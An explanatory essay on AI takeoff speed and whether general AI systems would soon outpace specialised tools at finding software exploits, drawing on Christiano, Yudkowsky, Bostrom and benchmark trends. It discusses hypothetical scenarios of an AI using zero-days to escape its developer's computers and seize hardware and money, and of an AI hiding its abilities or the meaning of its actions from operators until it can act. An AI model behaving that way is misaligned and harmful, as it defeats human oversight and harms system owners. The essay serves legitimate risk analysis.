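# Takeoff speed and whether a general AI system would quickly overtake specialised tools at finding software exploits

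## The dispute and the security terms it uses

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long that period will last. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its history of the argument in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought it could happen much faster. Hacking has since become a favourite test case because a program without a body can still break into other computers.

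The disputed scenario is roughly as follows. A laboratory finishes a new general system, meaning an AI trained for a wide range of tasks rather than one field. The system is extraordinarily good at reading program code, and it finds flaws in widely used software that nobody else knows about. It uses those flaws to get out of the computers it runs on and into other people's, where it can steal money and run on more hardware. Nobody stops it in time, because people can't guard against flaws they don't know exist.

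The standard reply is that people will build specialised tools long before any general system reaches the level in the scenario, because such tools are useful and profitable. A specialised tool is software designed or trained mainly for finding or exploiting flaws. On this view, criminals will attack with these tools and defenders will repair the flaws the tools find, so the world will be used to AI-driven attacks by the time the general system arrives. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* suggests that AI discovery of flaws could spread as reverse engineering did. Reverse engineering (working out what a program does without having its source code) was laborious manual work until products such as IDA Pro made it accessible to many people.

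Those who make the rejoinder accept all this but doubt that it will matter for long, because they expect a general system to outdo the specialised tools soon after it appears, or even before anyone considers it especially powerful. The 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that a substantial part of high-impact research into software flaws, maybe most of it, will consist of pointing an AI coding agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* argues more broadly that more data and computing power have improved AI fairly consistently, while specialisation has done much less well. Another commenter reasonably asked for benchmarks.

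### Three questions in one

People on both sides tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

1. How fast does AI ability grow after it crosses some threshold, a level beyond which progress changes in rate or kind?
2. Do capable specialised hacking tools exist by then?
3. How soon does a general system pass those tools?

Takeoff speed is the broadest of these, since it concerns AI ability as a whole, and forecasters do not agree on how to measure it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a definition based on elapsed time and one based on economic growth can give different results if the gains happen inside laboratories. The existence of tools is a matter of historical record. Overtaking is a comparison within one field, and its date may have little to do with the date of any takeoff. A general system that is mediocre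 at most things could overtake the best specialised tools at finding flaws years before anybody would call it human-level.

The answers combine freely, except that where no capable tools exist there is nothing to overtake.

| Growth after the threshold | Capable specialised tools exist? | General system passes them | Resulting situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Yes | Late | Specialised tools set the pace for years; the standard reply holds in full |
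| Slow | Yes | Soon | General systems lead in hacking but improve gradually, probably in many hands |
| Fast | Yes | Late | Ability soars elsewhere while the old tools remain the best way to find flaws |
| Fast | Yes | Soon | The tools exist and buy little time |
| Slow | No | – | The general system leads by default, from a low starting point |
| Fast | No | – | The original scenario |

The combination most easily missed is a slow takeoff in which a general system still overtakes specialised tools quickly. Proof that takeoff will last thirty years would not show that specialised tools will keep their lead for even thirty weeks. It is just as easy to mistake a forecast of rapid progress in one field for a forecast of fast takeoff. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes the coming improvement as a "step function" and expects it to change exploit development within months, but its forecast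 is limited to that field. A reader could accept all of it and still agree with Hanson that takeoff will last decades.

The standard reply also has to change if general systems pass the specialised tools while still fairly weak. A later, stronger general system would then arrive in a world already used to earlier general systems. That may be as reassuring as a world full of specialised tools, or nearly so, but it is a different claim and needs different evidence.

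### Hacking as a superpower

Hacking regularly appears in this literature largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute Bostrom's main argument, describes them as domains that would quicken a takeoff. They are intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter with this list, mentions that an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control.

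In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI starts out as a program that is good at designing AI. It improves itself, the improvements help it make further improvements, and in the process it acquires the superpowers it lacked, including hacking. On this account, hacking skill is a by-product of takeoff, so a fast takeoff would also mean quickly overtaking specialised tools. This is probably one reason people argue about takeoff speed and overtaking as if they were the same thing. Bostrom also thought that building a machine with even one of the superpowers looked about as hard as building general AI. If he was right, a narrow program with superhuman hacking ability and nothing else is unlikely, though many narrow programs could still be useful for hacking without being superhuman at it.

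And merely useful programs matter here, because of how Bostrom defines a superpower. The word suggests some absolute height of skill. His definition is relative: an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. It follows that no two agents can hold the same superpower at once. (Strictly, Bostrom attaches the "rest of civilisation" condition to intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, and measures hacking against other agents such as computer security experts. The reading group's summary applies the condition to all six. Outdoing each rival is easier than outdoing all of them together, but on either reading the yardstick is what everybody else can do.)

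An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the world has 5,000 researchers who look for serious flaws by hand and find one each per month, and a new AI finds 50,000 a month. The AI finds ten times as many as everyone else combined, so it has a superpower on any reading. Now suppose the researchers get tools that make each of them twenty times as productive. Together they find 100,000 a month, twice as many as the AI, even though its skill hasn't changed.

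The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it has two weaknesses. First, a general AI system can run the same flaw-finding software that the researchers run, and if that helps it as much as it helps them, it regains its lead. It cannot so easily make up for the flaws that the researchers have already found and fixed. Second, adding up ability is itself a problem, because an intruder doesn't need more flaws than the rest of the world has. It needs only one that the owners don't know about, in the right piece of software. An AI could therefore fall well short of Bostrom's condition and still carry out a good part of the scenario.

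Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He restates Bostrom's list (hacking becomes the ability to "hack into human-built software across the world") and then argues that the danger does not depend on it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google. If even a small share of those copies did the work of competent security researchers, they could easily exceed the combined ability of the human profession, even with no single copy better than a good human. However, the estimate assumes that the copies' owner has the large amount of hardware needed and wants to use it that way.

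### The life of a flaw

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, explains the basic vocabulary in *The Coming AI Hackers*. Modern applications generally contain hundreds if not thousands of bugs, which are mistakes in their specification or programming. Most are so obscure that users never notice them. A few are *vulnerabilities*, which an attacker can trigger on purpose to gain something. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to get unauthorised access or control. Each exploit is specific to its target, so one that works against a certain maker's operating system won't work against another maker's router in front of it. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

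A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, who have therefore had zero days to fix it. The term describes who knows about a flaw, not how severe it is, so even a trivial flaw can be a zero-day. A catastrophic flaw stops being a zero-day once the maintainers learn of it, even if millions of machines are still exposed. The scenario at the start of this section is about zero-days because it depends on the AI knowing about flaws that the defenders don't.

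Two more terms come from AI. A language model produces text, including computer code, in response to other text. It becomes an *agent* when surrounding software, called a *harness*, lets it act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command, until the job is done or the money runs out. The harness also gives the model tools, divides up the work and checks the results. A harness for security research might give the model a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes), divide a large program among many copies of the model, and discard any reported flaw that a test cannot reproduce. A general model in an elaborate harness therefore already has a good deal of specialised machinery around it, so the line between "general" and "specialised" is less clear than either side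 of the dispute would like.

Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went through all the usual stages. It entered the library by accident, in a version released in March 2012. The code did not check the length of a message, so strangers could read fragments of a server's memory, including any passwords or keys they contained. The maintainers did not know about the flaw for two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, within days of each other. They reported it, and on 7 April the OpenSSL project published a patch that essentially added the missing check.

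By then everyone could see what the flaw was, but it was still unclear how much an attacker could do with it. The worst case was theft of a server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the site. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare had tried and failed to extract a key in their own tests, and they began to suspect that it might be impossible on servers like theirs. On 11 April they put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try. Somebody had the key within hours. Cloudflare's engineers understood the flaw and could easily have patched it, but they had not managed to exploit it fully. Meanwhile, the Canada Revenue Agency was attacked before it had repaired its systems, and it lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers.

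Finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws are different skills. Finding a flaw means noticing that code can do something its programmers did not intend. Exploiting it means steering that misbehaviour towards a useful result, often past protections designed to prevent this. Fixing it requires knowing what the code was supposed to do, so that the repair removes the flaw and leaves the rest working. Defenders want to find every flaw, which is much harder than finding the one working flaw an attacker needs.

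Finding a vulnerability, reverse engineering a program and writing an exploit or a patch can all be time-consuming, so AI could speed them up a great deal. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) contrasts these tasks with actions such as scanning a network or downloading malware, which already take so little time that AI has little to add. AI need not speed up all the slow tasks equally. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, says that AI systems are improving at both finding and patching flaws, and that the consequences for attackers and defenders depend on how each ability develops. Similarly, a general system might pass the specialised tools at writing exploits well before it passes them at finding flaws, or the other way round, so a single date for when it overtakes them at "hacking" would hide the difference.

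## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

Calling a takeoff "fast" can be as ambiguous as giving a single date. People who predict a fast takeoff may mean that it will take little calendar time, or that ability will jump above its earlier trend. Some mean that the world economy will go from ordinary to explosive growth with almost nothing in between. Others mean that one project will get so far ahead that nobody else can catch up. Any of these could happen without the others, so two forecasters can both predict a fast takeoff and expect very different events.

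### Duration and continuity

Calendar duration depends on where a forecaster puts the start and end points. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky's early estimate ran from a few hours to a few years for this reason. The starting point is especially hard to choose because machines are better at some tasks than others. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive in all conditions. In the same way, an AI that has matched people at everything will already be far beyond them at many things. A forecaster who starts counting there will find a shorter takeoff for the same history than one who starts when AI first matches people at programming.

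Progress is continuous if it stays on its earlier trend. If AI ability had grown by the same large percentage every month for ten years, and at that rate went from human level to far beyond it in six months, the takeoff would be very short but continuous. If instead one discovery brought AI up to human level by delivering fifteen years' worth of progress overnight, and progress was then slow for forty years, there would be a huge discontinuity followed by a slow takeoff.

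Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, divides that second story into two parts. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that general AI will arrive abruptly, and an "explosive aftermath" is a sudden transformation of its abilities once it exists. People often discuss the two together and so come to assume that each depends on the other. Strictly speaking, takeoff covers only the aftermath, since it begins at roughly human level, but much of the debate about takeoff speed concerns the period before that. The standard reply about hacking tools also concerns this earlier period. If weaker tools come first, AI hacking emerges gradually and people get some time to deal with the risks, but it doesn't follow that the aftermath will be gradual too.

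### Christiano's output test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across a large firm or the whole economy. He expects the latter, and makes the testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls takeoff slow if this happens. He still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

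If output doubles in *T* years, it grows on average by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. It now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting several years in which the world economy grows far faster than it does now, before growth becomes even faster. If successive doublings took four years, two years and one year, output would rise eightfold in seven years and the takeoff would still count as slow.

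Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling will also come before the first two-year doubling. This condition excludes some abrupt takeoffs that pass the main test. If output grows at 3% a year for a long time, then by 84% in one year and 100% in the next, the last three 3% years and the 84% year together multiply output by 2.01 (1.03³ × 1.84). That is a complete four-year doubling, and it ends just as the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff passes the main test even though there was almost no warning in the growth figures. It fails the additional test because output grew by only about 27% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling began.

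Yudkowsky has objected to using output to measure takeoff speed. Governments can keep useful AI off the market for years, so self-driving cars might add nothing to output before a much more dangerous system exists. An AI might also hide its ability. In Scott Alexander's illustration, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. It does best to hide its ability for a year. In both cases, ability rises smoothly while output stays flat, so the eventual change seems sudden.

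Economic output is an even worse guide to progress in hacking. An AI that stole a billion dollars would mostly transfer existing wealth, and one that repaired ten thousand software flaws would barely affect growth figures. Christiano's test suits his question about the whole economy, and it usefully fixes the numbers in advance. But it doesn't measure how quickly general systems are improving at one kind of work.

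### The size of a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress:

size of jump in years = (observed score − score expected from the trend) ÷ yearly slope of the trend

For instance, a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings was a little over five years by this measure. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technologies. The group had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases.

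The formula breaks down when a count starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from none to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes these cases and argues that an important first step would also show up in some broader measure with past data. By the same reasoning, the number of serious software flaws that anyone finds in a month is a better measure of overall progress in hacking than the first time an AI breaks into a particular kind of system unaided.

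Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Using models released up to the summer of 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

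If Astra's release date is 3 September, 67 days separate the two. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the gain over that time would have been about 2.6 points, but it was 5. The extra 2.4 points equal about two months of progress at that rate. Counting from 9 September, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Astra, would add six days to the two months.

Other choices change the answer more:

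| Expected score for Fable 5.2 | Excess in points | Excess in time |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's 169, plus 14 points a year | 2.4 | 2 months |
| Epoch's fitted trend line, about 167.9 on 9 November | 6.1 | 5 months |
| Astra's 169, plus the older rate of 6 points a year | 3.9 | 8 months |
| Astra's originally published 166, plus 14 points a year | 5.4 | Nearly 5 months |

The trend line gives a larger figure than the first row because Astra was itself about three months above the line. The last row is a mistake because it subtracts an old score from a new one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's earlier score as 166, but Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so the subtraction counts the recalculation as progress. The five-month figure probably has a smaller error of the same kind, since Epoch fitted the line to scores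 it had collected by 1 September.

The scores are also subject to measurement error. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, an earlier record holder, ran about three points either side of its score. Three points are equivalent to eleven weeks of progress, so an excess of two months could easily be noise. Fable 5.2 looks a little more unusual against the trend line, because it is at the upper edge of the 90% range Epoch had predicted for a new record. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable but "just one data point", which seems right.

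All of these figures are far short of ten years. A ten-year jump on this index would be 140 points above the trend, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ten years may be an unfair standard, since the trend is barely two years old and the field advances so much in a year that even a one-year jump would be startling.

A trend can also speed up without a sudden jump from one model to the next. The largest change in Epoch's record happened this way, so anyone looking only for jumps would miss it. Epoch's rate for the earlier models, which lacked the step-by-step "reasoning" that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, was about 6 points a year. At that rate, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 145. The newer trend had reached 165 by then, about three years' more progress at the old rate, and no single release accounts for most of the difference.

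### Steady progress that looks sudden

The index is only one way to draw the graph, and another can turn the same progress into a leap. Consider a task with 32 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.9³² of the time, or about 3%. Raise the reliability of each step to 98% and the whole task succeeds about 52% of the time. Suppose that this takes four years, at two percentage points a year:

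| Year | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3% |
| 1 | 92% | 7% |
| 2 | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | 96% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 52% |

The middle column has no discontinuity. In the right-hand column, a straight line through years 0 to 3 rises by about 8 points a year and predicts 35% for year 4. The actual figure is 52%, which the line would not reach until more than two years later. An intrusion into a company's network is a chain of this kind, so researchers who report only completed intrusions should expect jumps.

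Real attackers can often retry a step, which makes the effect stronger. If a failed step does no harm and the agent gets one more try, reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and success on the whole task rises from 3% to about 72%. A better harness could produce this gain with no change to the model.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this horizon. A steady rise of 14 points a year on the index therefore corresponds to about a sevenfold increase in the time horizon each year, which curves upward on a graph in hours. When Epoch AI tested for an acceleration, it used the logarithm of the time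 horizon, which makes steady doubling a straight line.

A measure can hide a gain in capability. Astra set a record on Epoch's index, but on the main index of Artificial Analysis it only tied with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, so a later model could not show a jump on that test even if it were far more capable. A pass mark can instead make a small gain look large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Improvements that stay below that standard leave the verdict unchanged, but one more small improvement may eventually reverse it.

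Such jumps are still real. Yudkowsky argued against Christiano that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, and still arrive suddenly by the measures they care about. A network's owner, for example, cares whether an intruder gets in, not how reliable each step of the attack was. People have a chance of seeing the change coming only if they are plotting the smooth curve beforehand.

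### One project ahead

A fast takeoff in the last sense means that a single project outpaces all the others. AI Impacts thinks a party could arguably gain a decisive advantage only after some large discontinuity. In October 2026 the leading companies were close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 on the Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap equals less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Fable 5.2 then took a five-point lead, but later in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top.

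These are leads among released models, and a company could be further ahead with a model it hasn't released. More importantly, the same lead in months is a larger lead in ability when progress is faster. At 14 points a year, a project two months ahead leads by about 2 points. At 140 points a year, it would lead by about 23, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If every project sped up, one could therefore pull far ahead in ability without any discontinuity and without increasing its lead in months.

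### Smooth progress that outruns institutions

The definitions are hardest to reconcile when progress is smooth but too quick for anyone to respond. AI Impacts describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, with each step only slightly faster than the last. The group says this is "not strictly" a discontinuity, but that if growth sped up enough, it would look much like one to the people living through it. Such a takeoff is fast in calendar time. It could be fast or slow by Christiano's test, depending on how soon companies and governments let the new systems do paid work. Whether one project pulls ahead depends on how closely its rivals follow.

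For an institution, the important measure is how much AI ability changes while it prepares its response. Suppose a regulator needs eighteen months to write a rule. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the best models gain 21 points in that time. If Epoch's rough conversion still holds, that is a little over four doublings of the time horizon, so the finished rule would apply to systems that handle tasks about eighteen times as long as those the regulator first studied. This would happen even without a sudden jump in ability. Smooth progress gives people warning of trouble, but whether they also have time to prepare, as the usual case for a slow takeoff assumes, depends on how quickly ability rises in calendar time.

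The same thing can happen to a company that installs all its security patches on one day each quarter. If patches come out evenly through the quarter and attackers need three months to turn a new patch into an exploit, the company always installs patches in time, but only just. If the attackers' time then halves smoothly every six months, they need six weeks after half a year, and the company is late for half of its patches. After a year they need about three weeks, and the company is late for three-quarters.

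## The case that weaker hacking systems come first

Smooth progress warns people of danger only if they meet weak systems before strong ones. Christiano argues that they will, because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. The other half of the thought, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* phrases it, is that "slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool". Written out in steps, the argument is:

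1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so it becomes possible sooner.
2. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful.
3. When something useful becomes possible, people build it and use it without waiting for the full version.
4. Therefore people will be using a slightly worse version before the full version exists.

Short statements of the argument usually include only the first two premises, but the argument also depends on the third, because a useful machine has no effect if nobody pays for it.

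The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse version, which should have had a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to the present. How gradually usefulness grows depends on how nearly each version matches the next. If each version is 90% as useful as its successor, the version ten steps before the full system is still 35% as useful as the full system. If each is only half as useful, the version ten steps back is about a thousandth as useful, and most people would never notice it.

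### A flaw-finder that works one time in ten

Consider a hypothetical tool that searches programs for serious flaws. Each run costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, so finding a flaw costs $500 on average. If a buyer pays $5,000 per flaw, the tool's owner makes $4,500 on each. A tool that always succeeded would make $4,950. The weaker tool is therefore 91% as profitable per flaw, and its owner can make up for the slower rate by running more copies.

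These figures leave out the cost of checking. Checking costs little if a failed run produces no report, or claims a crash that a computer can quickly try to reproduce. But if each failed run produces a convincing false report that an expert paid $150 an hour needs four hours to dismiss, nine false reports add $5,400 to the cost of each real flaw, and the tool loses money.

The figures also depend on each run having an independent chance of success. The tool might instead always succeed on the easiest tenth of programs and always fail on the rest. It would still earn money, but extra runs would never get it into the other programs, and their owners might not hear of it until a better tool arrived.

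Finding flaws is close to the best case for Christiano's argument, because failed attempts usually do little harm and each success is useful on its own. Failure matters more in other kinds of hacking. An AI trying to escape its developer's computers unnoticed has little use for a method that works one time in ten, because the nine failures would probably get it caught.

### How often technologies jump

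If a technology arrives in one leap, there is no slightly worse version to build first. Robin Hanson, the economist on the gradual side of the 2008 debate, calls this issue "lumpiness". Bergal (2019), reporting a conversation with him, explains it as the question of how much AI will advance through a few big improvements, compared with a steady trickle of small ones. Hanson expects the trickle, and in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives this as his reason for doubting that one small system could suddenly improve itself past everybody else. If improvements are small, a project that finds one gains only a small lead, and it would need an extraordinary run of them to get far ahead of everyone else.

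Hanson also thinks that human-level AI is a century or more away, but a reader can reject that date and still accept his point about lumpiness. He has named some evidence that could change his mind, such as two big lumps in a row or unusually lumpy citations in recent AI research, which would suggest that a few advances mattered far more than the rest.

AI Impacts searched for jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a very large steamship, the *Great Eastern*. About 32% of the 38 trends contained at least one such event. That is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends after people suggested them as likely jumps. The count also depends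 on how clear a break from the trend has to be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 63 events, including unclear cases, that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

In her data, a trend had on average only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, or roughly 1% per decade. Yet such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends, because each covered a lot of progress in very little time. Whether weaker systems come first depends on whether AI reaches a particular level of hacking skill by a leap, so an estimate should start nearer 14% than the yearly figure, which applies to whether AI hacking will leap ahead next year. Under either figure, gradual progress is more likely than a leap.

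*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its verdicts rest mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article and on personal judgement. Of the 50, 19 seem to have had a discontinuity at some point and another 13 might have. Twelve (24%) had a "big" one. A guess that about a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test gives a base rate of 8%, rounded up to 10%. The paper raises the estimate to 30% for AI, based on intuition and past forecasting experience rather than calculation.

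In the comments, a reader familiar with AI Impacts' methods objected that some entries are very broad. A field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it may well contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. This was a fair worry, but the share of entries with a big jump was 24% among both broad and narrow ones.

These rates also cover the whole life of a technology, so the chance of a jump over a shorter period is lower. For AI, the analysis combines its 30% chance that a jump is coming at all with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if one is. Over ten years, that gives 0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5%. A higher base rate therefore does little to weaken the premise that a slightly worse version is possible first. The analysis also notes that the rates may apply only while humans do the research, which could weaken the premise more.

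### When a worse version is useless

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a passage-by-passage commentary on Christiano's essay, which was published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky grants that precursors exist. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, he says, there was a pile of uranium that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He objects to Christiano's inference that a precursor with 95% of the technology also had a good share of the impact. He asks where anyone could find a company that came before Amazon, had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much.

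A system that writes a complete exploit only one time in ten is still useful to an attacker, just as word processors that crashed a lot were still useful to the people who put up with them for years. AI Impacts illustrates the worry that there may be no useful precursors with the example that half of a word processor is not a useful precursor to a word processor. That example fits an exploit that almost works, because it gets the attacker nothing, but not a system that sometimes writes complete ones.

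Yudkowsky's best example for hacking concerns concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while an AI that was certain of hiding everything could act. A tiny difference in skill might therefore produce an enormous difference in behaviour. In this case the weaker skill is close to useless to the AI, and it would also give the operators little to notice. But the argument applies to secret, all-or-nothing operations, and most hacking isn't like that, since a criminal who fails to get into one company can try the next.

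Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight shows that a technology can have useful precursors and still bring a sudden jump in performance. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Alcock and Brown then flew it in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the record-holding liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to get there at all, so the first one to make the distance was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

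Hacking tools could follow the same course. A tool might get steadily faster and cheaper at breaking into ordinary software, but be unable to get past one of the protections on a bank's network. The bank would see no AI intrusions for years. Once the tool got past that protection, it would attack the bank with all the speed it had gained in the meantime. Grace adds that an observer could have predicted the missile jump by watching rocket speeds climb. The bank could likewise have watched what the tool was doing to everyone else. The gradualists' most useful reply is that people can get warning from weaker versions if they look beyond their own case.

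In the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, Christiano also argues that people build AI to be useful, so usefulness should improve fairly steadily even if less important properties jump. Grace's data give this some support. Her trends in features of individual products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and unclear ones, while her other trends averaged 0.7. Even nuclear weapons, which Christiano regards as the biggest exception to his argument, partly fit the pattern. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and then the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong, weight for weight. But when Grace's group compared costs, it was not clear that the bombs were any cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect.

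If hacking resembles these cases, the average cost of finding a flaw should fall fairly smoothly, while the number of targets an AI can break into should grow in sudden jumps.

AI Impacts also answers the argument that software is special because anyone can copy it a million times overnight. It replies that this has always been true of software and rarely causes a jump, because a new program, such as an audio player, usually replaces one that was slightly worse. This reply depends on a slightly worse program already being in wide use, so it would not apply if the first competent AI hacker had no predecessor worth copying.

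### Money, permission and secrecy

A worse version can be possible and useful without anyone building or using it. Yudkowsky's first reason is that the slightly worse AI may not produce a result exciting enough for a company's board to spend $100 million on making the system bigger, so the next version gets the money and leaps ahead.

Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-3 was such a leap. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest language model before it had 17 billion and was only a few months old. Some commenters saw a possible jump. Others replied that the results followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, so only the spending could have jumped. One of them estimated that even a secret $1 trillion project, at a time when leading AI projects cost about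 $100 million, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Four years is short by the standards of AI Impacts' survey, but it would be a very long time for a bank that had to deal with the resulting hacking system.

Flaw-finding needs less of this kind of support than most uses of AI. In the invented example above, a tool with a 10% success rate paid for itself from the first few flaws, so no board had to gamble on it. Making it much better might still cost a lot, but its owners would have earnings to show by then.

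Yudkowsky's other obstacle is permission. He says technology can already produce a vaccine design in a day, so designing one in an hour would do little good when most of the delay is bureaucratic. This example fits hacking poorly because criminals don't seek approval, and a programmer rarely needs permission to search her own code for flaws. Permission matters more once she has found a flaw, because a hospital may have to test a patch for weeks before installing it. Attackers can therefore benefit from a weak AI system sooner than some defenders can, which makes the early period less safe than Christiano's argument might suggest.

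Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A developer might use its early systems only on its own premises, or decline to release one because it is too good at hacking. A few people would then use the weaker version, but everybody else would encounter the stronger one first. Another commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. European shipbuilders could have seen it as continuous. Christiano's premises establish that somebody will have the weaker system first, but whether potential victims will know about it depends on who has it.

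People may respond poorly even to a clear warning. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when governments were plainly alarmed but still let regulators work at their usual pace. Ben Garfinkel takes a milder view in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He argues that although people have not dealt with climate change adequately, they saw it coming and are much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. He also expects gradual progress to expose safety problems in minor forms before they appear in disastrous ones. Both men can be right, since a poor response to a warning can still be better than none.

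### A world not yet transformed

If useful but weaker systems come first, they should change the wider world before the strongest ones arrive. Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". He thought weaker AI would first make the economy grow by, say, 50% a year, and that growth would take years, rather than months or decades, to go from there to 100%.

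By 2026 people were arguing about whether takeoff had begun. World output had not come close to doubling in four years, and AI's effect on it was hard to see. Some concluded that takeoff had not started, so nobody could yet know whether it would be slow. Others thought it had started in an unexpected form, with systems that fall short of people in some respects but speed up work in programming and mathematics. The sceptics had a good answer, which was that if takeoff has already begun, or if superintelligence is only a few years away, then it has begun in a world that looks fairly ordinary, which Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

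An ordinary-looking economy is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than it seems, however. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Let AI output triple every year and human output stay constant:

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the next year |
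|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

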